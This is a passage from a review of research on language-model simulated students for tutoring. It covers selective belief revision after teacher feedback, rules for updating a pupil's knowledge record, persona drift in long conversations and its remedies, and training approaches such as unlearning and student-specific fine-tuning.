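| Model | Gain on Malrule | Gain on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
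| Qwen3-4B | 0.555 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.090 |

The models revised their beliefs far less often after misaligned or generic feedback, and largely continued to revise them after targeted feedback. Qwen3-4B also disputed feedback more often when it didn't address the belief. Selectivity scores rose substantially from near zero, but even the best was only a little over halfway to a perfect score.

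The team then compared two ways of building on this. The first used about 2,000 preference pairs per model, each containing an ideal reply and a worse one that the fine-tuned model had written, but it added little. The second was reinforcement learning with a reward that matched the score. It rewarded the model for reaching the correct answer after targeted feedback and penalized it for doing so after the other kinds. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, this raised the targeted flip rate without raising the misaligned one. In the fourth, Llama on Eedi, both rates rose. Do and colleagues suspect that Eedi's misconceptions are too finely divided for a weaker model to tell similar ones apart.

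Models trained on one dataset also improved substantially on the other, so they had not just memorised particular problems. But the generic feedback was always the same sentence, so a model could have learned to resist only that sentence, not empty criticism in general. Testing with varied wording would be easy. The problems were all mathematical, and language models wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback and classified the replies. The trained models were also small, and a larger model might be harder to hold back because it can solve more of the problems.

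Training a pupil only to be stubborn would be a mistake. Ma and colleagues trained four models to keep correct answers under pressure, then checked whether they could still correct wrong answers when given evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 32.9 points less often, but its rate of justified corrections fell by about 50 points. Training on both goals at once helped, but resistance to pressure and justified correction did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, possibly because the parts of the network behind the two behaviours overlap considerably. The experiment tested assistants, but a pupil faces the same conflict because it must resist "try again" and accept a good explanation.

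*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to hold a misconception also applied it to problems where it didn't belong, which made them worse at solving those problems correctly.

### Checking a message before changing the record

Before a system with a stored knowledge state changes a belief, it can use a separate step to check whether the teacher's message addresses that belief.

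Most memory systems use criteria other than whether the teaching addresses a belief to decide when to revise it. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), an agent updates its notes after criticism, makes bigger changes after lower scores, and replaces older notes that newer feedback contradicts. This suits an agent that is trying to improve, but a pupil that worked this way would rewrite the most after the harshest criticism, even if the criticism contained no teaching.

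Filtering feedback by its relevance to the task wouldn't fix this. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) describes a gate for teams of agents that favours new records relevant to the task and different from those already stored, judging both by similarity between texts. Misaligned feedback is on topic by design, so it would probably pass. A correction of the wrong-end misconception might even be rejected as too familiar, because "keep the upper half" looks so much like "keep the lower half". *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) weights updates by how reliable the evidence seems, which helped on a test full of contradictions and outdated facts. But a teacher's feedback about midpoints can be reliable even when the pupil's problem is with the range.

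For a pupil, the step needs to compare the message with the particular belief. Ambati and colleagues did this in AdaTutor, in the step that updates the pupil's labels. The prompt for that step contains fairly strict rules. This is how they would apply to a binary search pupil who keeps the lower half when the middle item is too small, and so can't find 44:

| What the teacher says | Label for the range update afterwards |
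|---|---|
| "That's wrong, try again." | Misconception |
| "44 is the sixth item." | Misconception |
| "Round the midpoint down." | Misconception |
| "Keeping the lower half is your mistake." | May become unmastered |
| "The lower half is all too small, so move the lower end to just past the middle." | Mastered |

The fourth row solves Raphael's problem by allowing a pupil to lose a false belief without immediately gaining the right method. The rules also require the label "misconception" when the pupil accepts an invalid method from the teacher. Reflect-Respond, by contrast, tended to keep correct information and discard false information.

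Ambati and colleagues tested the update step with a comparison inspired by Do and colleagues. They used 40 maths problems, half with a pupil who lacked a skill and half with a pupil who had a misconception, and gave each pupil five kinds of feedback from the same starting point. Relevant feedback changed the label in all 40 cases. The other four kinds (a request to retry, irrelevant information, help with a different skill and the bare answer) never changed it.

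Pupils who were told only the answer were right 82.5% of the time with it in view and 7.5% of the time without it, and their labels stayed the same. The system had distinguished repeating an answer from learning a method, which a flip rate can't do.

This is the best evidence so far that a rule for writing to memory can make a pupil selective, though the test was easier than the one Do and colleagues used. The update prompt named retry requests, irrelevant remarks and bare answers as reasons to leave the label alone. The misaligned feedback concerned another skill, whereas in their test it concerned another misconception about the same kind of problem. With 40 cases, zero wrong updates is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. In ordinary tutoring sessions, an automatic judge found that the tutor's feedback supported 29 of 31 label changes.

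A developer could make the rule stricter by requiring the update step to quote the teacher's words that address the belief and those that supply the new method. A program can check that both quotations appear in the teacher's message, but not that the model has interpreted them correctly. A message that only says "try again" would give the model nothing relevant to quote.

A correct record doesn't guarantee a faithful reply, since a pupil can keep the right misconception in its record and still write the correct answer. In the 40-problem test, where each pupil had only one relevant difficulty, the replies followed the labels in about 89% of the cases where the skill came up. In a separate check of 180 replies during tutoring, only 61.1% were consistent with all the gaps and misconceptions that applied. The automatic judge's figures are rough, since human annotators labelling similar replies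 agreed with each other only 41.8% of the time.

Plausibility ratings are unlikely to reveal whether a simulated pupil revises a belief only when the teaching addresses it, because a pupil who suddenly understands after an empty remark can still seem natural. *PEARL*, whose simulator AdaTutor drew on, had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate simulated pupils on how consistent their state was and how believably they changed. PEARL's simulator scored 4.24 and 4.54, compared with 3.12 and 3.87 for the simulator from MathDial, an earlier tutoring dataset.

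*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the reply itself. The system asks the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular pupil will do next, including how much of the tutor's help that pupil will take up, rather than to be the pupil. An ordinary program turns the prediction into limits on the reply, such as one specific error at one specific step, and the system rewrites any reply that breaks them. On two sets of real tutoring conversations, it reproduced the real pupils' errors, matched by type, place and cause, 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best alternative. Those figures measure how well the system predicts real pupils. Testing it with targeted, misaligned and generic feedback would show whether its simulated pupils also keep a mistake that nobody has addressed.

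## What happens to the assigned role over long interactions

A pupil that keeps its misconception through one round of feedback can still lose it forty messages later. Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned role or instructions as an interaction grows longer. Suppose the binary search pupil says in message 5 that it doesn't know which end of the range to move. In message 60 it writes a perfect loop, though nobody has taught it the update. A developer can narrow down the cause by reading the text the model received before it wrote message 60:

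| Cause | What the developer finds in the input | What memory can do |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction has left the context window | The profile is missing, or a summary has blurred it | Put it back |
| The instruction has lost influence | The profile is there word for word | Repeat it closer to the reply, which helps only partly |
| The agent's own departures have become examples | Earlier replies already show the pupil updating the range | Little, unless the developer also removes those replies |

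Memory fully fixes the problem only when the cause is a missing instruction. If the profile is present and the pupil has already leaked, either of the other causes could be responsible. To find out which, the developer can replace the leaked replies with ones that fit the profile and generate message 60 again. If the pupil now gets stuck on the loop, its earlier leaks probably caused the problem.

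### Two chatbots with different instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be very happy. Afterwards, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a short program to score the new answer from 0 to 1. For the French speaker, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with a test question and a scoring program.

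Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 did better, but its stability still fell by 10%. A simulated pupil talks with a teacher, so it might start explaining things if it picks up the teacher's habits. However, the experiment tested habits such as language and format, not how much a character knows.

The system prompt was still at the start of every input, but Li and colleagues suggest that it lost influence through attention decay. When a model writes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. The team added up the weights on the system prompt's tokens to get its share of attention, π. In LLaMA2-7B, π stayed almost level while the agent wrote each reply but dropped sharply between replies, after the partner had spoken. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the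 growing text, π would have declined smoothly.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of the attention from π to πᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so the total stays 1. With *k* = 0.5, a prompt that had 9% of the attention would get 30%. The team compared this with repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages. Both methods reduced drift but made the model somewhat worse at a general knowledge test. For the same loss on that test, split-softmax kept the model at least as stable overall as repetition did. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition better late.

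Boosting attention reduces drift, which gives some support to the attention-decay explanation but doesn't show that decay is the main cause. Split-softmax also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which developers don't have for most commercial models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old.

### Personas on newer models

Several 2026 studies test drift with simulated students who have ADHD, because psychologists already have standard questionnaires for its symptoms. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), the simulated students' ratings of their own symptoms did not detectably change between turns 3, 6 and 9, but observer ratings of their behaviour did. For students with moderate symptoms, observer ratings fell by 2.82 points on a 36-point scale in unscripted conversations and by 0.1 points in scripted ones.

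*Stable Personas* (2026), which used conversations of up to 18 turns, offers a reason for such a gap. A model filling in a questionnaire about itself can use the persona text, while an observer has to infer the persona from the model's behavior. Asking the binary search pupil to write the loop is therefore a better test than asking "Do you know how to update the range?", which mostly checks that the profile is still in the model's context.

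*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drift, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. A simulated student told a friend about the school day over 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, all four models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages without seeing the persona. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 out of 54 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. The fitted trend suggests that about 8 points of this 20-point drop occurred between turns 4 and 8.

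Newer models clearly still change over a conversation, but the fall in the judges' ratings may exaggerate how much of the role they lose. A real student might also describe trouble concentrating in class and then move on to other subjects, leaving the judges fewer symptoms to rate. The study had no real students for comparison. This could also explain why scripted conversations stayed stable in the earlier study, if the scripts kept returning to the symptoms. A pupil's ignorance is easier to test fairly, because a tester can ask for the loop at any point.

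How far a model drifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models moved from their default assistant character in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to it when discussing code and writing, but moved far away when discussing therapy or philosophy. If talking about code keeps a model near its default character, that helps a coding assistant, but a programming lesson may pull a simulated pupil back towards that default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related argument, that without a human partner a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

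### When a model builds on its own earlier answers

The best evidence that a model's own replies can mislead it comes from ordinary problem-solving. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into small pieces, which a language model playing the user supplied over several messages. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts in later messages.

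The 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces rather than all at once. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Splitting the information across two messages was enough to lower performance. Models tended to guess the missing details, offer a complete answer too early, and then keep relying on it after new facts arrived. Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document about as well in pieces as all at once, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones.

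The researchers also tried repeating information, using four of the tasks and two models:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| A new piece in each message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| A new piece in each message, plus all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| A new piece in each message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

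Repeating everything at each turn recovered 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's (the paper's own estimate is 15 to 20%). A recap in the final message recovered more, but a real system can't identify that message in advance.

The recap also helps separate the causes because its final message contains the same information as the single message with all the pieces, so nothing is missing or far back in the text. Yet the models scored about 18 and 14 points lower after the recap. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the models' failed attempts. A pupil that leaks the range update in message 8 could similarly build on that reply, even if its profile appears again in message 9.

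This is an inference, because the models were trying to solve problems, not play a role. Getting lost also does not make a model good at playing a beginner, because its mistakes then depend on the order in which it received the facts, when they should follow from the pupil's profile.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss in the strongest current models is less certain. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write that even frontier models still have the problem, but they tested their remedy only on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer a request split across several messages as it would answer the same request in one message. The models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance.

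Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the original explanation. They attribute the loss to the model misunderstanding what the user means, rather than to a lack of ability or reliability. If they are right, the 39% figure applies less to simulated pupils, because their profiles describe the role in full from the start, though the loss after a complete recap would still need explaining.

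A model can also copy its partner, a problem called echoing. In *SPASM*, Luo and Guy Laban (2026) reduced it by changing only the labels in the transcript. Their program stores who said what, then shows each agent its own lines as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". They tested this with 50 personas in conversations of up to 20 messages. Drift fell with all three models, and human checkers found no echoing. They measured drift with questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations, which may miss changes in behaviour, as self-ratings do. Still, correct labels take almost no effort, and developers of simulated pupils should check them.

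Earlier replies can also strengthen a role. *Point of Order* (2025) simulates speakers in civic debates with models fine-tuned to imitate particular people. As a simulation went on, these models often became easier to identify. The paper attributes this to the growing transcript's increasing resemblance to their training data. Faithful early replies might similarly support a simulated pupil's role, which makes early leaks especially worth preventing.

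### Comparing the remedies

Leins and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of remedies. They ran 200 conversations for each of these conditions:

| Remedy | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when ratings drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
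| Full persona, when ratings drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviour, when ratings drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The program added each message to the student's input for one reply and then removed it. The percentages start from the second rating, because no remedy could take effect earlier. Over the whole conversation, the specific correction cut the fall by about 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7.

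Intervening only after drift was detected worked no better overall than intervening on a schedule, and the trigger went off so often that it did not reduce the number of interventions. The short reminders had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms, perhaps because "remember your persona" gives a model little help with a subtle role. A pupil with one small gap in its knowledge is also a subtle role, so short reminders may not help there either.

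For the specific correction, a separate model compared the student's latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. The 87% result probably overstates how well this works, because the model based its corrections on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure success, so it could tell the student exactly which symptoms to show. A fairer test would use a different scale to judge the result. Even so, telling a model what has gone wrong seems more promising than repeating the whole role.

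Reinserting the full persona more often made little difference to the overall decline in ratings, which was 2.12 points per checkpoint with five insertions and 2.19 with three. When the program had just reinserted the persona, ratings rose by an average of 0.82 points by the next checkpoint, and without it they fell by 5.19. If each insertion kept ratings stable for four turns, five in a row should have stopped the later decline, so part of the benefit after each insertion was probably a rebound from the drop before it. The researchers ran the two schedules separately, so the comparison between them is rough.

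Another option is to retrieve facts about the persona. Leins and colleagues describe two 2026 systems that do this. One keeps different kinds of persona knowledge in separate memories and corrects failures, and the other guides the model to recall its persona before replying. Both reportedly improved role-playing, but without a common measure it's hard to compare them with reminders. Retrieval mainly solves the problem of missing text, but most of the failures examined in *We Are What We Remember* happened even though the memory had reached the model.

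Checking a draft against the profile before sending it should do more to prevent bad examples, because it can stop a leak before it enters the conversation. MATHVC and HACHIMI-II both check replies this way, but none of the drift experiments above tested it. The monitor in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* read messages only after the student had sent them, so the out-of-character ones stayed in the transcript. A draft checker that gave equally specific corrections might work better. Its corrections, like a profile, would have to name the gap without stating the missing rule.

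Restarting had the largest effect in the problem-solving experiments, where a new conversation with all the pieces in one message recovered 93 to 94% of the loss. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. For a pupil, the new conversation could start with the original profile, the record of what the teacher has taught and perhaps the last few messages.

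Persistent memory can help when a pupil's own leaks have become examples, because the developer can discard the old conversation and keep the lessons. However, the record must not contain the leaks, and a restart can't prevent new ones. In the comparison of conversation formats by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat often broke its profile even with no earlier conversation.

### What teachers noticed

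Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored the simulated pupils in MathDial, which ran on GPT-3.5. The teachers had averaged 35 conversations each. Two-thirds said the pupil sometimes seemed not to follow the earlier conversation. Just as many said their real pupils go off on tangents too, and one remarked that "they always contradict themselves".

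A simulated pupil can therefore be inconsistent and still realistic. But if it is meant to help trainees find one particular misconception, it probably has to be more consistent than an average child. The teachers' other complaints point more clearly to the underlying model as the cause. The pupils' knowledge sometimes jumped sharply instead of building gradually, they rarely asked questions, and they could be too quick to agree with the teacher.

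Teachers rated 21% of the MathDial conversations as not typical of a sixth-grader. Those conversations averaged 16 turns and cleared up the pupil's confusion 43% of the time, compared with 12 turns and 83% for the typical ones. Pupils may become less realistic as a conversation goes on, but unrealistic behavior could also make conversations longer, since a pupil who stays stuck needs more turns.

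### Profiles built from a student's history

*Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated students on real ones. Its system, ProfileRL, writes a profile of a student from their last eight answers to maths questions and last three tutoring conversations. The profile covers the student's mastery of each skill, how that mastery is changing, misconceptions, typical behaviour in conversation and writing style. A second model uses the profile to predict what the student will say next. The data came from 670 students on an online learning platform.

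The scores below are the proportion of predictions that matched the real student's message. The last column covers only messages in which the real student made a mistake:

| Method | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with the student's history in its prompt | 0.495 | 0.466 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with the history | 0.602 | 0.479 | 0.111 |
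| ProfileRL, also with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.516 | 0.149 |

ProfileRL was best on every measure, but it reproduced only about 15% of the errors. In a separate test on part of the data, replacing the raw history with a profile alone raised the error score only from 0.112 to 0.115. Training both models further, with a reward for profiles that helped predict the student's real messages, raised it to 0.150.

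In one example, GPT's profile of a student recorded no recurring misconception, while the trained model's profile included the student's uncertainty about the rules for square numbers. The short history can also cause omissions. If a student last showed a misconception nine questions ago and it didn't come up in the three conversations, the profile writer has no evidence of it.

These results don't show whether a history-based profile prevents drift. The model made each prediction from the real conversation up to that point, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. Duan and colleagues leave fully simulated conversations to future work.

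### The longest conversations tested

The study that held 28-turn conversations with simulated ADHD students measured symptoms, not knowledge. Of the studies described so far that directly measure what a pupil knows, Xu and colleagues' has the longest single conversations, averaging about 26 replies from the simulated child, or roughly 50 messages. The longest conversations for studying questioning are in Jin and colleagues' user study, where they averaged 43 messages with the full system. LearnerAgent's simulated year is a series of separate lessons and exams, not one long conversation.

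Both averages are far below the about 140 short messages that fit in GPT-4's first context window. In conversations of average length, the profile would therefore still be in the window without a special memory system. These studies provide almost no evidence about whether persistent memory can keep a pupil ignorant once its original instructions would otherwise have left the window.

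## Limiting knowledge by training the model

The methods described so far all leave the model an expert and tell it in text what the pupil should not know. A developer can instead train the model to answer like a beginner by default. The restriction is then in the model's parameters, so summarization can't distort it and the pupil can't rewrite it. Training also addresses the competence paradox more directly, because it changes how the model tends to answer before it receives any prompt.

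### Making a model worse at Python

Machine unlearning is training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (March 2026) applied it to a simulated pupil. The researchers collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 Python topics, some from programming websites and some written by ChatGPT-5.1. They chose the 16 topics with the most questions as the ones to forget, then divided the questions like this:

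| Set | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| To forget | 903 | The 16 target topics |
| To keep | 441 | The other 6 topics, plus about 190 questions on the target topics |
| To test | 730 | The 16 target topics |

The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each question the model was meant to forget, the team built a target from three plausible wrong answers and trained the model to move its answer probabilities towards it. Another part of the training objective was meant to preserve the model's performance on the 441 retained questions.

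The original model answered about 85% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% after unlearning with 10% of the target questions, and to below 50% with 40% or more. The test questions were not the ones used for unlearning, so the training did more than teach the model to reject particular answers. But guessing among four options would give 25%, so a pupil that scores just under 50% still retains a good deal of Python knowledge.

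The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't show whether training damaged the model's other abilities. It reports no scores for the six topics the model was supposed to keep, or for anything outside Python. Without them, we can't tell whether the model forgot the target topics or just became worse at multiple-choice questions.

Dividing the questions this way also sets a general level of competence rather than a particular gap, because the model had to stay able to answer some questions on the same topics it was forgetting. For a binary search pupil with a narrower gap, the developer would have to collect many questions on updating the range for the model to forget, choose others on loops, sorted lists and midpoints for it to retain, and then test it on both groups.

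According to the abstract, unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompting alone, but the paper compares the unlearned model only with the original one and leaves the comparison with prompting to future work.

### Teaching the knowledge back

The team restored the lost knowledge in two ways. One was to retrain the model on the original questions and correct answers. The other was a lesson in which the model answered a question and explained its choice, a judge model assessed both, and a coach running on DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the mistakes. If the model had not mastered the question, the program retrained it on the conversation and let it try again.

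Both methods recovered some of the lost accuracy, but neither recovered all of it. Coaching worked best after mild unlearning. In lessons on exception handling (how Python deals with errors), the pupil that had forgotten 10% began to improve within the first few rounds, while those that had forgotten 30% or 50% stayed at a low level for much longer.

The experiments did not include a control in which the coach taught an unrelated topic. Further training of any kind might undo some of the unlearning, so the recovery shows that the model can relearn, but not that it relearns only what the coach explains.

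The researchers present one exchange as evidence of genuine conceptual change. The pupil had to choose the reason a programmer would write `raise NewError('msg') from original_error`. Before the lesson, it chose the option that says this hides the original error for security. Afterwards, it correctly chose the one that says this links the two errors to help with debugging. Both times, its explanation was close to a paraphrase of the option it had picked, so the exchange is clearer evidence that its answer changed than that its understanding did. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rewrote the pupil's replies to improve their grammar and tone, so their fluency is hard to interpret.

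According to its abstract, the paper analyzes how the pupil's questions changed over time, but it contains no counts of questions. The setup gave the pupil little reason to ask any, since its job was to answer and the coach's was to correct. The paper also describes the pupil's errors progressing from partial misconceptions to more persistent misunderstandings as more knowledge was removed, but it doesn't count errors by type.

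### Simulators trained on real students

Unlearning starts with an expert and takes knowledge away. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained models to imitate particular people, using records from chess players, learners of English and maths students. They began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages. The first stage pooled the records of many people in a subject to teach the model what they have in common. The second continued the training on one person's records:

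| Subject | People in the pool | Pooled records | People simulated | Records for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 100,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| English writing | 200 | 7,800 | 15 | 73 |
| Maths | 200 | 23,400 | 15 | 153 |

Pooling the chess records made the simulator more accurate. When the team replaced the pooled records with one player's 1,000 records repeated 100 times, the simulator predicted 46% of that player's moves, down from 51%, averaged over three players.

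About 80% of the training records pair a problem with what the person actually did, such as the move they played. In the rest, the person has made a mistake, a tutor comments on it, and the model learns to produce the correct answer. These two kinds of record correspond to two scores. Fidelity measures how well the simulator matches the person's own responses. Responsiveness, R, measures how it reacts to guidance:

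R = correct answers after guidance / mistakes that received guidance

The comparison model was GPT-5.4, with a description of the student in its prompt:

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | R, GPT-5.4 | R, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

StudentSim wins every comparison, but the fidelity results are weaker than they look. In chess, its prompt included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program trained to predict human play, but GPT-5.4's did not. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, so a fairer estimate of the gain from training is about 6 points rather than 28.

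In maths, the lead over GPT-5.4 is about 26 answers out of 990. The real students answered 70.6% of those problems correctly, so a program that always gave the right answer would have scored 0.706, higher than either model, even though it would be useless as a simulated beginner. Yang and colleagues don't report fidelity separately for the problems that students got wrong, which someone designing a simulated beginner would need.

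*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found a similar effect. Prompted models beat fine-tuned ones at matching whether a student's reply was correct, mostly because they kept giving correct replies and most real replies were correct. Much smaller fine-tuned models did better on most other measures, even against a model with a "cheat sheet" in its prompt. This supports using training to capture the details of how students talk and what they know.

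### What responsiveness leaves out

A more basic problem with StudentSim's measure of responsiveness, R, is that it doesn't test whether a pupil learns selectively. Every piece of guidance in the test addresses the student's mistake, and the only acceptable response is the correct answer. R is therefore the targeted flip rate from the Selective Flip Score, without the two rates that the score subtracts. A pupil that gave the right answer even when told only "try again" could have a perfect R and a selectivity of zero.

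The measure also counts it as a failure when a simulated student stays confused. In chess, the tutor sometimes gave Socratic guidance, asking leading questions without naming the right move. StudentSim found that move 76% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 52%. Many real players would still have been stuck, so a faithful simulation of one of them would lose points.

Language models wrote the guidance afterwards for the real players and maths students, so the data doesn't show how those people would have reacted to it. The English corrections came from real teachers, but even there the target was the corrected text, not the learner's next attempt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching a student's actual reaction is a separate question that would need controlled studies with real students. They also say the simulator covers only a single update after guidance, and leave learning, retention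 and forgetting over many interactions to future work.

The maths result calls for caution because the appendix reports that the same trained simulator, tested on a sample of 315 problems, had an R of 0.565 on one run and 0.952 on the next, a difference of about 122 answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rounding in low-precision arithmetic and report that the score is stable on the full set of 879. Rounding can change an answer when two options are almost tied, but it would be surprising if more than a third of the sample were that close, so the test is worth repeating before building on these simulators.

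The team also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor, rewarding it when its advice improved the simulated student's move. Chess players judged 90.5% of this tutor's responses free of seriously misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the StudentSim reward also penalized misdescribing the board and favored Socratic teaching, and the raters scored accuracy and suitability for a student who likes Socratic teaching. We therefore can't tell from this result how much the simulated student contributed.

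### Misconceptions need worked steps

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to give a model one chosen algebra misconception, which neither of the other projects attempted. They wrote a program that generates linear equations of 16 types and solves each one step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 known misconceptions. A student who multiplies only the first term in a bracket, for example, turns 3(2x + 4) into 6x + 4 instead of 6x + 12.

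The researchers count a simulated student as successful if it reproduces the misconception at least 90% of the time where the misconception applies, and correctly solves more than 90% of the other types of problem. These two conditions are close to the fidelity of error and boundary of competence that Yuan and colleagues ask for.

They first trained three small models to solve the equations correctly, with 2,000 examples of each type, and then trained them on between 100 and 3,200 examples of a single misconception. The models learned the misconception but also applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Mixing in correct examples largely solved this, and the models kept making the intended mistake. One correct example for every four wrong ones could be enough.

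The format of the examples was essential. When the training data contained only the wrong final answers, which don't show where the reasoning went wrong, the models reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples.

For the binary search pupil who moves the wrong end of the range, "44 is not in the list" would therefore be a poor training example. A better one would show the pupil looking at 20, noticing that it is too small, and keeping the lower half anyway. The developer would also need correct examples of finding midpoints and writing loops, so that the pupil makes the error only when updating the range.

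This result also suggests a limit of the unlearning study, which trained its model towards wrong options without any faulty reasoning behind them. That may produce a simulated student who is often wrong, but probably not one with a consistent misconception. However, Liu and colleagues tested only algebra and didn't have anyone teach their simulated students. We don't yet know whether a misconception learned this way would last through a conversation until the student hears the right explanation, and then give way to it.

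### Training compared with stored memory

| | Training the model | Storing a record beside an expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Can instil a chosen misconception, with hundreds of worked examples or more | Can name any gap, but the model may not follow a recorded misconception |
| Resistance to leakage | The restriction can't drop out of the context window, but nobody in these studies tested a long lesson | Strong when an empty record triggers a fixed reply, weaker when the pupil has to answer |
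| Learning during the conversation | Lasts only while the lesson is in the context, unless the developer trains the model again | The program adds a line to the record |
| Cost per learner profile | Suitable data and a short training run | A short piece of text |
| Inspecting and editing | Test the model with questions, then retrain it | Read the record and change it |

In 2023, Jin and colleagues argued for records. They pointed out that methods that alter a model require new training for each state of knowledge, while their own pipeline can run many different pupils on one shared model, each with its own small file. They also argued that such files are easier to explain and change. They did not measure the costs of either approach.

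Training a simulator for each student takes little compute with LoRA. StudentSim's 60 individual simulators took about 20 GPU-hours in total, or roughly 20 minutes each on one GPU, after about 150 hours of shared training. Getting enough data is harder, and a teacher who has just invented a pupil has no records to train on. The 15 simulated learners of English had written an average of 92 essays each, while half of the people in the full collection had written three or fewer.

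The cost argument against training still holds for someone who needs a few simulated beginners quickly, but it is weaker for an online learning platform that already has thousands of answers from its students. A small trained model is also cheaper to run, since it can reply in one call and Reflect-Respond needs four.

The argument that a stored record is easier to inspect has held up better. If the range update is missing from a record, a teacher can see that and add it, whereas nobody can find such a gap by reading a model's weights. Jin and colleagues suggest letting learners edit the record too, so that someone who already understands the basics could add them and go straight to a harder discussion. But a readable record is only useful if the pupil follows it, and Jin and colleagues' pupil answered binary search questions correctly even with reversed code in its record, so a teacher has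 to test a pupil with a record as well as one limited by training.

Training has a clear advantage in principle for preventing leakage, but there is little evidence of this in practice. It removes one cause of drift because the pupil doesn't rely on an instruction it could lose track of. A trained pupil could still slip once and then build on its own mistake. LoRA also leaves the original weights in place, so the extra weights may only suppress the model's knowledge rather than remove it. The best sign that training can keep working in conversation is that the pupils Do, Sonkar and Sachan fine-tuned became much better at ignoring irrelevant feedback, but that test covered only a single reply.

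Memory suits learning during a lesson better than training does. The unlearned Python pupil needed new training after each unsuccessful attempt, which would be awkward with a human teacher waiting. StudentSim can use guidance immediately, but its weights don't change, so the lesson is lost once it leaves the context. A pupil with a knowledge state can keep what it was taught for as long as the program keeps the record.

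### Trained models that also read a record

The two approaches have complementary weaknesses, which makes a combination attractive. Training could supply realistic mistakes, and a record could keep track of which ones the pupil still makes. Researchers have tested parts of this:

| System | Trained to act as a student | What it reads | Does the record change during a lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | Yes | A summary of the student's past results | No |
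| ProfileRL | Yes | A profile written from the student's history | No |
| Reflect-Respond | No | Facts and code | Yes |
| AdaTutor's students | No | A label for each skill | Yes |

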